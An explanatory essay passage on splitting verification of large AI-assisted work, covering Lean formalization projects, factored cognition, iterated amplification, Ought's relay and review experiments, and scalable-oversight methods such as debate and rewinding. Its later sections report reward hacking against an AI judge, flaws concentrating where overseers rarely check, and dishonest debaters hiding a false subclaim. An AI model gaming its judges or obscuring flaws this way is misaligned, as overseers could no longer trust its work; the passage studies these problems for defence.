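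Claimed and checked results also need different labels. The Equational Theories Project called an implication a "conjecture" if it had been proved only informally, and a public dashboard showed the number of conjectures. The dashboard kept a separate count for the same questions about finite sets, where contributors settled everything except one implication and its mirror image. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws*, a follow-up paper from March 2026, lists that implication as still open.

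A blueprint lets people contribute without understanding the whole project. Tao wrote in an online post that someone can prove a lemma without fully understanding the global proof, and someone who understands the proof can work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works. But a blueprint is hard to write for a proof that nobody has found yet. The Equational Theories Project started without proofs, so its contributors wrote the blueprint as they went and relied on other tools to track progress.

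### Dividing the work and fixing the statements

The Poincaré conjecture is that every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop can shrink to a point is equivalent to the three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a team at Peking University tried to divide up the work of formalizing it.

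From May 2026 the team gave AI agents broad tasks, such as formalizing a chapter of a book. The agents wrote about 500,000 lines of Lean, but progress was slow and the code was disappointing. It was hard to tell when a task was finished or why it had stalled, and mathematicians reviewed the code only after the agents had written it.

In September the team started again with about 90 milestones. Each was a result needed along the way, with an exact Lean statement and the definitions it used. Mathematicians reviewed the statements before or while the agents proved them. They first compared each statement with the published mathematics and with what later milestones needed from it. They then examined the statement as Lean had interpreted it, because Lean can fill in assumptions not visible in the code. Agents could report a problem with a milestone but not change it. The team finished the main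 formalization in just over two weeks and spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers.

Zhang and colleagues give the milestones much of the credit. This is plausible but hard to test, because the second attempt also followed months of preparation and had access to newer AI models.

Prove2Me, the platform behind Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, also relies on milestones that people choose. A person called the captain proposes a goal, the definitions it needs and a list of milestones. The captain's AI agent can write the Lean code, but the captain has to confirm each statement individually. For captains who don't read Lean, a second agent translates the code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original statement, and the captain compares the translation with the original. Nobody can edit a statement after publication. Agents can then add any number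 of intermediate lemmas, which nobody has to review.

The *Prove2Me* paper (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a formal statement that silently departs from its source "contaminates everything above it". In Lean, the damage is mostly wasted effort, because the kernel would still reject a false final theorem. Split checking without a kernel lacks this protection, so if a checker approves a false lemma, the error can reach the final result.

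### Matching workers to parts

*Choir*, by Qi and Weber (2026), describes a system that lets volunteers lend their AI agents to a formalization project. An orchestrator agent writes the theorem statements and publishes them as tasks. Volunteers' agents claim a task by commenting on it, and the first to comment gets it. If that agent is then silent for a day, its claim lapses and the task returns to the pool, whereas Mason's claim on the quasithin case had no time limit.

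The person in charge of a Choir project can keep weaker AI models off difficult tasks. An agent that finds a task too hard can propose splitting it into smaller lemmas, provided it proves that the lemmas together imply the original statement. The orchestrator then publishes the lemmas as new tasks. This seems sensible, since an agent that has tried to prove something often knows more about which parts are hard than one that has only planned the proof.

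An automatic audit recompiles every submission. It rejects new axioms and undeclared gaps, and it confirms that the worker has not altered the statement. For the proof assistant Lean, the audit also checks that the definitions behind the statement are unchanged. For Isabelle and Rocq, two other proof assistants, it compares only the statement's text, so a worker could add an assumption that changes the statement's meaning without changing its words. The orchestrator or a person would have to notice the added assumption.

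Letting people choose their own tasks also means that quick workers take most of them before slower ones have a chance. Srinivas and Tao (2024) discussed this drawback in the first days of the Equational Theories Project. It could matter more for checking than for proving, because a slow reader may be the one who notices a subtle error.

### Testing reports and passing on corrections

*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents formalized Richard Hamilton's 1982 theorem about positively curved three-dimensional spaces in nearly two million lines of code. A leader agent keeps the goal and the mathematical route. An orchestrator tracks open tasks and assigns them to short-lived workers. The leader receives summaries instead of the workers' logs, so that small details do not crowd out the plan.

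Chow and colleagues call this "a division of context, not a hierarchy of trust". The orchestrator checks each report against the actual code and Lean's output, regardless of which agent wrote it. Some workers try to refute a proposed statement before anyone tries to prove it. If one of them claims to have a counterexample, the orchestrator runs it before changing the statement. By contrast, group theorists in 1980 had no complete proof to check Mason's report against.

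When a statement turns out to be wrong, everyone who relies on it needs to know. On Prove2Me, one agent planned a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about high-dimensional cubes, using a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version of the lemma with the missing condition, and the old one remained on the platform, marked as false.

The Poincaré team found a similar omission in a milestone about comparing two loops. The statement took for granted that a ring-shaped surface connected them, so the team made this an explicit assumption, and later results had to supply the surface. After a correction like this, the coordinator reopened the affected reviews and let other work continue. In the classification, nobody seems to have done this after Mazet corrected the calculation for M22.

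### What coordination costs

Chen and colleagues explain that without agreed statements, several agents may formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways and be unable to use each other's work. Milestones reduce this waste but do not end it. The Poincaré team eventually removed about 400,000 of its 3.2 million lines because the final theorem did not depend on them.

The Hamilton group and its collaborators were formalizing the Poincaré conjecture at the same time. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton-Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Qin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents the result. A second formalization takes a lot of work if the aim is only to establish the theorem, but it also provides a second check. The two formalizations are not fully independent, because both teams borrowed from some of the same libraries and the Peking team adapted some of the Hamilton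 group's code. Both teams recorded what they took and from where, so a reader can work out which parts are independent.

Coordinators can also become bottlenecks. Chen and colleagues note that in some large projects, every change must pass through a single queue before joining the shared code, and the queue limits how fast the agents can work. Choir's orchestrator reviews every submission that passes the audit. Qi and Weber acknowledge that it might lose track of the mathematics in a project the size of Mathlib, and suggest that a hierarchy of orchestrators might help. They have tested Choir mainly on textbook material. Tau Ceti, a Lean library that welcomes AI contributions, has AI models review submissions against written criteria. TauCetiProject has switched off the automatic reviews for now, but contributors can run the same reviews on their own AI subscriptions.

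Coordinators can save time by leaving most statements unreviewed. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. In Choir, the person in charge decides how far the orchestrator may act alone, so a project could finish without anyone reading most of its statements. This is mainly a problem for people who later reuse its lemmas.

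Only a few people may understand the plan itself. When the Poincaré agents got stuck on a curvature estimate, mathematicians had to work out that the available theorem did not apply and supply the missing argument. Even a project's leaders can be wrong about how their proof works. Chow and colleagues found that their final proof never used a general theorem that was in the code, so a tempting description of the proof as relying on that theorem was false.

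### Who could have prevented the harm?

Coordination also determines who can stop a mistake. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study agents who decide one after another, where some possible outcomes are harmful. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided harm whatever the others did.

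Suppose three factories must each dump a load of waste in a lake, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, the third will kill fish whatever it does. But neither of the first two could have guaranteed a good outcome, because the third might have chosen badly. If a factory is responsible only when it could have guaranteed a good outcome, then nobody is responsible. If one company had controlled the second and third factories, it could always have saved the fish, so it would be responsible whenever they died.

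A system has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any assignment of decisions to agents achieves this, an assignment with only k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds such an assignment or shows that none exists.

The proof gives every point in the process a safety level, with harm at level 0. A decision can lower the level by at most one, and there is always an option that does not lower it. If the process starts at level k or higher, one agent can make all the decisions at level 1, another all those at level 2, and so on up to k. The process must then fall through all k levels to reach harm, so if it does, each of the k agents must have lowered the level at least once when it could have avoided it.

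The theorem guarantees only that k agents could each have prevented the harm. They might all fail to because they share a blind spot, and the theorem gives no probability for this. It also assumes a complete map of the possible decisions and their outcomes, which nobody has for a large research project. And an agent can have a strategy for preventing harm without knowing it. Several group theorists might have prevented the premature announcement of the classification by insisting on a complete proof of the quasithin theorem, but none did.

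The result also depends on how responsibility is defined. On another definition that Mohsen and Naumov discuss, an agent is responsible only if it removed the last chance of a good outcome, as the second factory did in the example. When agents act one at a time, at most one can be responsible in this sense, so no assignment can provide 2-oversight.

Even so, k-oversight seems a reasonable minimum. If only one agent can stop a mistake, the mistake gets through when that agent fails. Mohsen and Naumov suggest (k+1)-oversight as a defence against k colluding agents, but it works only if the remaining agent uses its strategy.

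### Is the coordinator a single overseer?

Having somebody choose the goal, approve the milestones and decide when the work is finished doesn't bring back the single overseer, because coordinating is a much smaller job than checking everything. On the Poincaré project, several mathematicians shared the job of reviewing about 90 milestone statements, while the code ran to millions of lines.

It also matters whether other people have to take the coordinator's word that the work is finished. Most mathematicians had to take Gorenstein's word that the classification was finished, because few could check for themselves. In a Lean project, anyone with enough computing power can check whether the agents have proved the goal. A coordinator with a bad plan can waste months of work, but cannot make an unfinished proof pass Lean's kernel.

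The coordinator comes closest to being a single overseer when choosing the statement of the goal, because no kernel can check whether it is the right one. This choice gave neither team much power over the Poincaré conjecture, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, marked as needing a proof. Qin and colleagues confirmed in Lean that their theorem proves that statement. Few tasks outside mathematics come with a goal that other people have already stated so exactly. Without one, whoever decides what counts as success has much more influence over the result, and everyone else has less to check that decision against.

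## Can the judging of AI work be divided into small pieces?

Lean's kernel can check a proof, but not a transport plan or a legal opinion. If an AI system writes a plan too long or too technical for one person to assess, several people have to share the judging. This is difficult even when the AI system is doing its best to help and makes only honest mistakes.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can break hard judgements into small ones and give each to someone who sees little of the whole. Ought (2018), a nonprofit research lab, said it was exploring whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking among workers "who don't know the big picture". The group theorists behind the classification did not rely on an assumption this strong, since most of them knew roughly how their own case fitted into the proof.

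### Iterated amplification

To train an AI system, somebody usually has to demonstrate a task or judge how well the system did it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method for tasks where nobody can do either. One of their examples is designing a public transport system, where one person's judgement may be poor and the real results take ten years to appear. The method, iterated amplification, works in rounds:

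1. A person receives a question and several copies of an AI assistant.
2. The person splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy, and combines the answers.
3. Developers train the assistant to produce the combined answer by itself, in one step.
4. The person starts again with copies of the improved assistant, which can handle larger questions.

At first the assistant answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help and learns only what the person can answer alone. The person can then use those simple answers to work out slightly harder ones, which the assistant also learns. The assistant has more to learn as long as a person working with several copies of it does better than a single copy.

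If all goes well, the final assistant approximates a huge team of copies of the person. For example, if each question splits into five, ten levels of splitting produce nearly ten million questions at the bottom. Nobody has to assemble that team, because each round adds only one level.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a 2020 version in which the person and the assistants also act as overseers, inspecting the new model from time to time during training.

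### Judging a long report

Suppose an AI system has written a 100-page report recommending that a city build a tram line. An official has an hour to decide whether the costs are right, and has several AI assistants to help.

The official asks one assistant how many trams the budget pays for, and it finds 20 in the chapter on costs. The official asks another how many trams the timetable needs. That answer isn't in the report, so the assistant has to split the question again. One copy finds that a round trip takes 120 minutes, and another finds that a tram leaves every 4 minutes. The timetable therefore needs 120 ÷ 4 = 30 trams, ten more than the budget pays for.

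The official has found a serious mistake without reading either chapter. Separate checks of the costs and the timetable might have found nothing wrong with either. In the next round of training, the assistant learns to answer in one step whether the budget covers the timetable. The official can then ask something broader, such as whether the whole report uses consistent assumptions.

But the official found the mistake only by thinking to compare the two numbers. If nobody had asked how many trams the timetable needs, the assistants could have answered every question correctly and the budget would still have been ten trams short. Somebody has to check that the list of questions is complete, just as somebody has to check that a proof covers every case.

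### The case for small pieces

The method's main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of an assistant can do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is likely, since organisations often do much better than individuals even though their members have conflicting interests. Copies of an assistant should be easier to manage, because developers train them only to answer the questions they receive. The copies can also work one after another, so a task doesn't have to be one that many workers can do at the same time.

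The assistant can learn even when the cooperation is very inefficient, such as when ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one. It also doesn't have to keep working in pieces after training, because it can find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting is inefficient, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody can split.

Small pieces also make the training practical. Developers can collect many examples of people working for ten minutes or a day, but very few of people working for a year. Because a person decides how to combine the answers, the assistant can learn what people care about as well as how to do the task. The usual alternative is to train it on something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction ratings, and it may then learn to get high ratings without being useful.

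Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. One was to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 16 shuffles, the system can ask where 8 shuffles send it, and then where 8 more send it from there. The assistant learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers.

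These puzzles were easy to split, and a fixed program, rather than a person, split them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence on whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks.

### Can an insight survive being cut up?

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagines intelligent agents who start out knowing only arithmetic and each work for a single day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asks how a succession of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus.

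Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. By contrast, a person who doesn't know calculus can get some idea of a second derivative by thinking about acceleration. He could see the agents succeeding only if they followed instructions that ran a much more capable mind, as people could run a computer program with pencil and paper. None of the agents would understand what that mind was thinking.

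He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky argues that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". Similarly, the agents' good intentions could not guide a project they didn't understand. They would not know whether anyone was using the optimization method for good or harm.

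Christiano replied in notes added to Yudkowsky's text. He agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts can still behave badly. He hoped to start with weak agents that weren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them without adding any pressure towards harmful goals. He also thought that people who each worked for only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He said the disagreement was about whether thinking can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

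Christiano was not certain of the answer. In *Prize for probable problems*, a post that asked readers for arguments that his approach could not work, he suggested that some important parts of thinking might be too big for amplification.

Other people have asked how small the pieces can be. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could plausibly replace one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could replace one working for a week. A newcomer with a week can learn what the others have found and add to it, but one with ten minutes may not even finish reading. If everyone has only ten minutes, no one ever has enough of the problem in mind to make progress.

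Another commenter answered that a group can divide both a theory and the work on it, with one person responsible for each condition the theory has to meet. A group could also replace a flash of insight with a long search through possible ideas, if it could reliably recognise a good one.

This reply seems stronger for oversight than for invention. An overseer is given the idea, often with an explanation, and only has to judge it. For Hessian-free optimization, the overseer could also test the method by training some networks. But if an idea has no such test, somebody still has to understand it, and learning enough to do so may take more than a day.

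People can divide some kinds of work, as they do on assembly lines. The dispute is about whether a difficult task is likely to contain at least one important piece that nobody can divide further. One such piece could spoil the result. A large group of honest judges might also favour persuasive answers over correct ones, because each judge passes on whatever seems most convincing, and an answer must convince many judges in a row to reach the top.

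### How large were the pieces in mathematics?

The classification of finite simple groups gives little support for dividing work into very small pieces. Its contributors often spent years on a single case, as Mason, Aschbacher and Smith did on quasithin groups, so they were much more like the scientists who work for a year than the ones who work for ten minutes.

They were mostly finding proofs, which takes longer than checking them. But checking was slow too. Even Granville, who knew the subject, needed weeks to referee one paper. Someone who didn't know group theory and had ten minutes to read a page of Walter's 1986 paper probably couldn't have said what the page was about, let alone that it relied on a false claim.

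Formalization projects have used much smaller pieces. The AI agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem divided the proof into thousands of small theorems, and an agent could prove one of these without knowing what the rest were for. This is probably the best evidence that factored cognition can work on something very hard.

It also depended on conditions that most work doesn't meet. Each piece had an exact statement that the kernel could check a proof against. Mathematicians had already found the argument, so the agents knew it could be divided into workable pieces. Even so, while the agents on the Poincaré project could carry out most of the plan in small pieces, they needed help when they got stuck from mathematicians who could see why the plan had failed.

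### Ten minutes each

In the autumn of 2018, researchers working with Ought directly tested splitting work into very small pieces, in an experiment called the Relay Game. Volunteers worked on programming problems that required some mathematics, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each volunteer worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the problem.

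The 103 programmers who took part started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers thought a programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, though the time was very unevenly spread. One problem passed through 41 people, who worked on it for almost seven hours in total without solving it. Somebody had made a mistake in a single line of code, and nobody who came later found it. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

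One volunteer recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The volunteer made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for.

The experiment can't show how well relays work in general. Most of the volunteers had little practice at handing over work, and the organisers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. A relay is also only one way to divide a problem. In iterated amplification, somebody keeps the original question in mind while others work on parts of it, but in the relay everyone had to start by learning the question.

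### One step of an argument each

Ought (2020) then ran an experiment closer to judging a report. A staff member read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The staff member then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, out of smaller claims and short quotations. Another person who had read the review chose quotations that counted against the claim.

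The judges had not read the review, and each was meant to judge a step without knowing the rest of the argument. They estimated how likely a claim was to be true, given the evidence for it. Ought rejected the main claim if the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, using 2,722 judgements. The full arguments had about four steps each. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings for combining the estimates, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. An overseer who mainly wanted to avoid approving bad work might find that acceptable.

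These settings make the results look too good, however, because Ought chose them after seeing the data. With two other settings that Ought reported, about four in ten of the accepted claims were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Arguments with an extra layer of claims did only slightly better than simple lists of quotations, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

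The mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one, the judges missed a gap in the argument for a false claim, which was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims said that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Both are compatible with the review, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic approach to history, and the argument never connected the excitement to the politics.

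With one of the looser settings, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence of this kind. The rules allowed the person arguing against the claim only to quote the review, so they couldn't point out what it had left out. Ought suggested letting people write objections in their own words. That would probably help, but someone would still have to notice the missing evidence.

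Ought also warned that its own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments. The results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how easily the judging can be split.

### Splitting questions with language models

Language models have made it easy to divide a question into many steps. In an early test, EleutherAI, an open research group, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 arithmetic problems with one calculation nested inside another. The group compared the answers the model gave when solving each problem all at once with those it gave when working step by step.

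| Levels of nesting | Correct in one go | Correct step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting helped a lot at every level, and its relative advantage grew as the problems got harder. Even with splitting, GPT-3 got five in six of the hardest problems wrong, because one mistaken step is enough to ruin the answer. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make far fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but a small error rate still adds up over many steps, as it did in the proof with 500 parts.

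Checking an answer can take less work than producing one, because a few small checks may test the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues, who analysed the conference schedule with hidden conflicts, give the example of multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in the usual way takes a million multiplications of individual numbers. A random test called Freivalds' check takes about 10,000, plus some addition, and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such tests miss a wrong answer at most one time in 32.

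People make mistakes in the tests too. A correct answer has to pass all five, so if a person does each test correctly 95 percent of the time, a correct answer may get through as little as 77 percent of the time. Adding more tests catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Zhang and colleagues worked out when several small checks meet both targets and one large check requiring the same effort does not. In their matrix example, five small checks meet the targets and direct multiplication doesn't, but they assumed, rather than measured, how tiring each task would be for a person.

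They also tried the approach with language models in both roles. One model answered hard science and general knowledge questions, and another challenged its answers. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest. A model's challenge to an argument about biology usually has no known chance of catching an error, unlike the test for matrix multiplication.

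### Overseeing a coding agent

Most people who oversee AI work don't have a list of small checks and must decide for themselves what to look at. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an obvious defect and failed the supplied checks, and in the other two, it had a silent defect and passed them. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

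In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code.

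Participants failed to fix 43 defects. For 34 of these, they never produced any evidence that could have exposed the problem. In the other nine cases, they had the evidence but overlooked what it meant or couldn't repair the code. The paper's conclusion describes participants as never producing the revealing evidence, which is too sweeping, because by the paper's own count they produced it in 35 of the 71 tasks.

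Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling good checking from bad. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Average confidence barely changed in the second half of the study, even though they had seen their results from the first. By contrast, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An overseer who collects reports from many checkers would therefore do better to ask what each one tested than how sure they are.

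Participants improved with practice. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second half, but that checking more often led them to recognise the defect. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the groups had only six and seven people.

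An obvious defect may have briefly made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this could be partly chance, and overall it made no difference whether a silent defect came before or after an obvious one. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone overseeing an agent that is usually right, because most of its work would follow a success.

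Splitting the checking might have helped with some of these defects, though Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test this. If somebody had listed the requirements and asked one participant to test refunds, that participant would have had little reason to rerun the supplied example instead. But splitting the work would also move part of the problem to whoever writes the list, since a person who doesn't think of refunds won't ask anyone to test them. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the refund task and only 8 percent in another, so some lists would be much harder to write than others.

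### Which judgements divide well?

Judging has divided well when people could write down in advance what each piece had to satisfy, as with the requirements for a conference schedule or the lemmas in a Lean project. The search for mistakes in long reports can often be divided too, because many of these mistakes consist of two conflicting facts. For example, assistants can separately find the number of trams given in each chapter, and then anyone can compare the numbers.

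An overall impression is much harder to divide. A film review may show that a film is unusual and very good by describing several scenes, although no single sentence says so. Ought found that such reviews were difficult to represent with a few short quotations, so its method tended to reject true claims about them. An AI-written policy report could be difficult to check for balance for the same reason, since every paragraph might be fair even if the choice of what to discuss favours one side.

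Debugging is also hard to divide when the fault could be anywhere, as the 41 people in the relay discovered. It is much easier to divide once somebody has narrowed the fault to one function and can say exactly what that function should return. A large code change therefore probably needs some reviewers who check individual functions against precise requirements, and at least one who knows what the program is for and spends long enough with it to ask about refunds.

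AI assistants make it somewhat easier to learn the context. A person who joined a relay could use up ten minutes reading the notes, whereas a current model can read a 100-page report in much less time. Pieces that were too large for a volunteer in 2018 may therefore be small enough for an AI checker now. The official with the tram report could give one assistant both chapters and ask it to look for any inconsistency, without first thinking to check the number of trams. But the official would then rely on the assistant to judge what counts as an inconsistency, and would need some way to tell whether it had looked properly.

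## Does split checking work when the worker may mislead the checkers?

The official with the tram report could assume that the AI system had tried to get its numbers right. Honest mistakes are no more likely in the parts that nobody will check. That may not be true of the mistakes made by a system trained on officials' approval. Suppose officials usually check the costs and rarely check the timetable. They will then approve more reports with flawed timetables than with flawed costs, and training will reinforce whatever produced the approved reports. After many rounds, most of the remaining flaws may be in the parts officials rarely check, even if the system never planned to deceive anyone.

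Passing a check is weaker evidence of good work when the worker may be trying to mislead the checkers. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture found that every statement they tested was right, which was a good sign for the statements they hadn't tested. It would have been a much weaker sign if Hales had known which statements they would test and had cared only about passing. An overseer can prevent a worker from preparing for specific checks by choosing parts at random after the work is finished. But random checks usually miss a single fatal flaw, and they don't help if checkers fail to recognise a flaw when they see it.

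In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its verdicts determined the reward. The judge's approval kept rising during training, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The researchers could detect this decline because they had the correct answers, which people overseeing difficult work usually don't have.

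### Encoding a proof so that a few checks find a flaw

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test the claims of a powerful worker who may be lying. In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions that the worker can't predict. In a standard example, a colour-blind person's friend says that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore very strong evidence of a difference that the colour-blind person can't see.

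A checker with a reasonable amount of time can verify the result of a computation by questioning a worker powerful enough to carry it out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a theorem showing that this works for any computation that needs a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take an astronomically long time.

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the worker writes the proof in an encoded form, and the checker reads a few randomly chosen places without needing a conversation with the worker. A theorem from the 1990s guarantees that any proof a computer could check in a reasonable time can be encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful test. The checker can repeat the test to become more certain.

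The encoding works by spreading any flaw over the whole text. Suppose a proof consists of 500 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 499 or less has the first number as its value at 1, the second as its value at 2, and so on. The worker writes down the polynomial's values at a million points instead of only 500. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 499 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes at least 999,501 of the million values. Someone who compared a single random value with the correct one would notice the change more than 99.9 percent of the time. With the original list, they would notice it one time in 500. (In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a large prime, which keeps the values small.)

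A real checker has no correct version of the argument to compare with, so the full method also encodes the rules each step must follow. An argument that breaks a rule at even one step then fails a large share of the possible checks.

This would deal with a single flaw among 500 parts, but only for an exactly defined computation. A Lean proof qualifies because the kernel applies fixed rules. In principle, Axiom could encode its formalization of the classification so that a few random checks would convince a reader. But anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the kernel on the whole proof, so there is little need for this.

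A transport plan doesn't qualify, because whether passengers would find a timetable convenient is a matter of human judgement, and no rule determines the answer from the rest of the plan. A worker could record the wrong answer and encode everything else correctly. The checker would find no broken rule, and could discover the lie only by asking a person that particular question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about both kinds of proof are false for computations that consult a black box, such as a human judge.

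### Robust conclusions and rewinding

Some conclusions don't depend on any small group of judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. Suppose an AI system reports that most of 1,000 public comments support the tram line, when a careful reader would count only 200. To support this claim, the system has to misreport at least 301 comments. A person who reads ten comments at random has less than a 3 percent chance of picking none of the misreported ones.

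If the result depends on every answer, the checker has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind works for all computations that consult a black box.

Even with a robust conclusion, the worker has to settle on its answers before it knows which ones the checker will look at. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to ensure this that works for AI systems but not for people, because it relies on saving a copy of the system's state and restoring it later. The checker asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The system doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. This assumes that restoring the saved state undoes everything that has happened since.

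Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small program that received only six pixels of an image at a time and recognised the digit 59 percent of the time. The computation determined whether most of a large number of these six-pixel samples supported a particular digit. With 67 million samples, the checker consulted the judge only about 80 times, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. With 256 samples, it consulted the judge almost as often, about 76 times.

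On the larger tests, the worker took roughly 60 times as long with the encoding as it would have taken to compute the answer alone. Guan and colleagues consider this comparison pessimistic because their program looked up the judge's answers in a table. If each judgement meant running a large AI model, the judgements would take most of the time and the encoding would add proportionally much less.

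The choice of task is a bigger limitation. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer who only wants to know what most glimpses support could sample about 80 of them and ignore the worker. The method is meant for computations that use the judge's answers in more complicated ways, but they didn't test any of these. They also picked images with robust results and didn't count the resources needed to save and restore the worker. The experiment shows that the method runs, but we don't yet know whether it helps with work that needs oversight.

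### Debate as a search for the part worth checking

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge, either a person or a program, decides who won. Training rewards the winner, so an attacker given the tram report would have a reason to compare the budget for 20 trams with the timetable for 30. The official would still have to confirm the two numbers but wouldn't have to think of comparing them.

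*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer debate about a large code change. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to find out which version is running. If each exchange halves the disputed part, 20 exchanges can narrow a million steps to one.

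In a debate, the opponent can point out which human judgement the worker has misreported, so the judge needs to ask a person only about that one. The checker in an interactive proof has no opponent to do this, which is why the theory of debate still holds when the work depends on human judgement and the theorems about interactive proofs do not.

But the original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw. Chen and colleagues also criticise the assumption that one debater will be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had acknowledged that this assumption depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

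### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 plausible subclaims, of which 99 are true and one is false. Neither debater knows which one is false. The honest opponent has good reason to think the main claim is wrong, but has to pick a subclaim to challenge, and a random choice finds the false one only 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, the judge examines a true subclaim and sees no reason to reject the argument.

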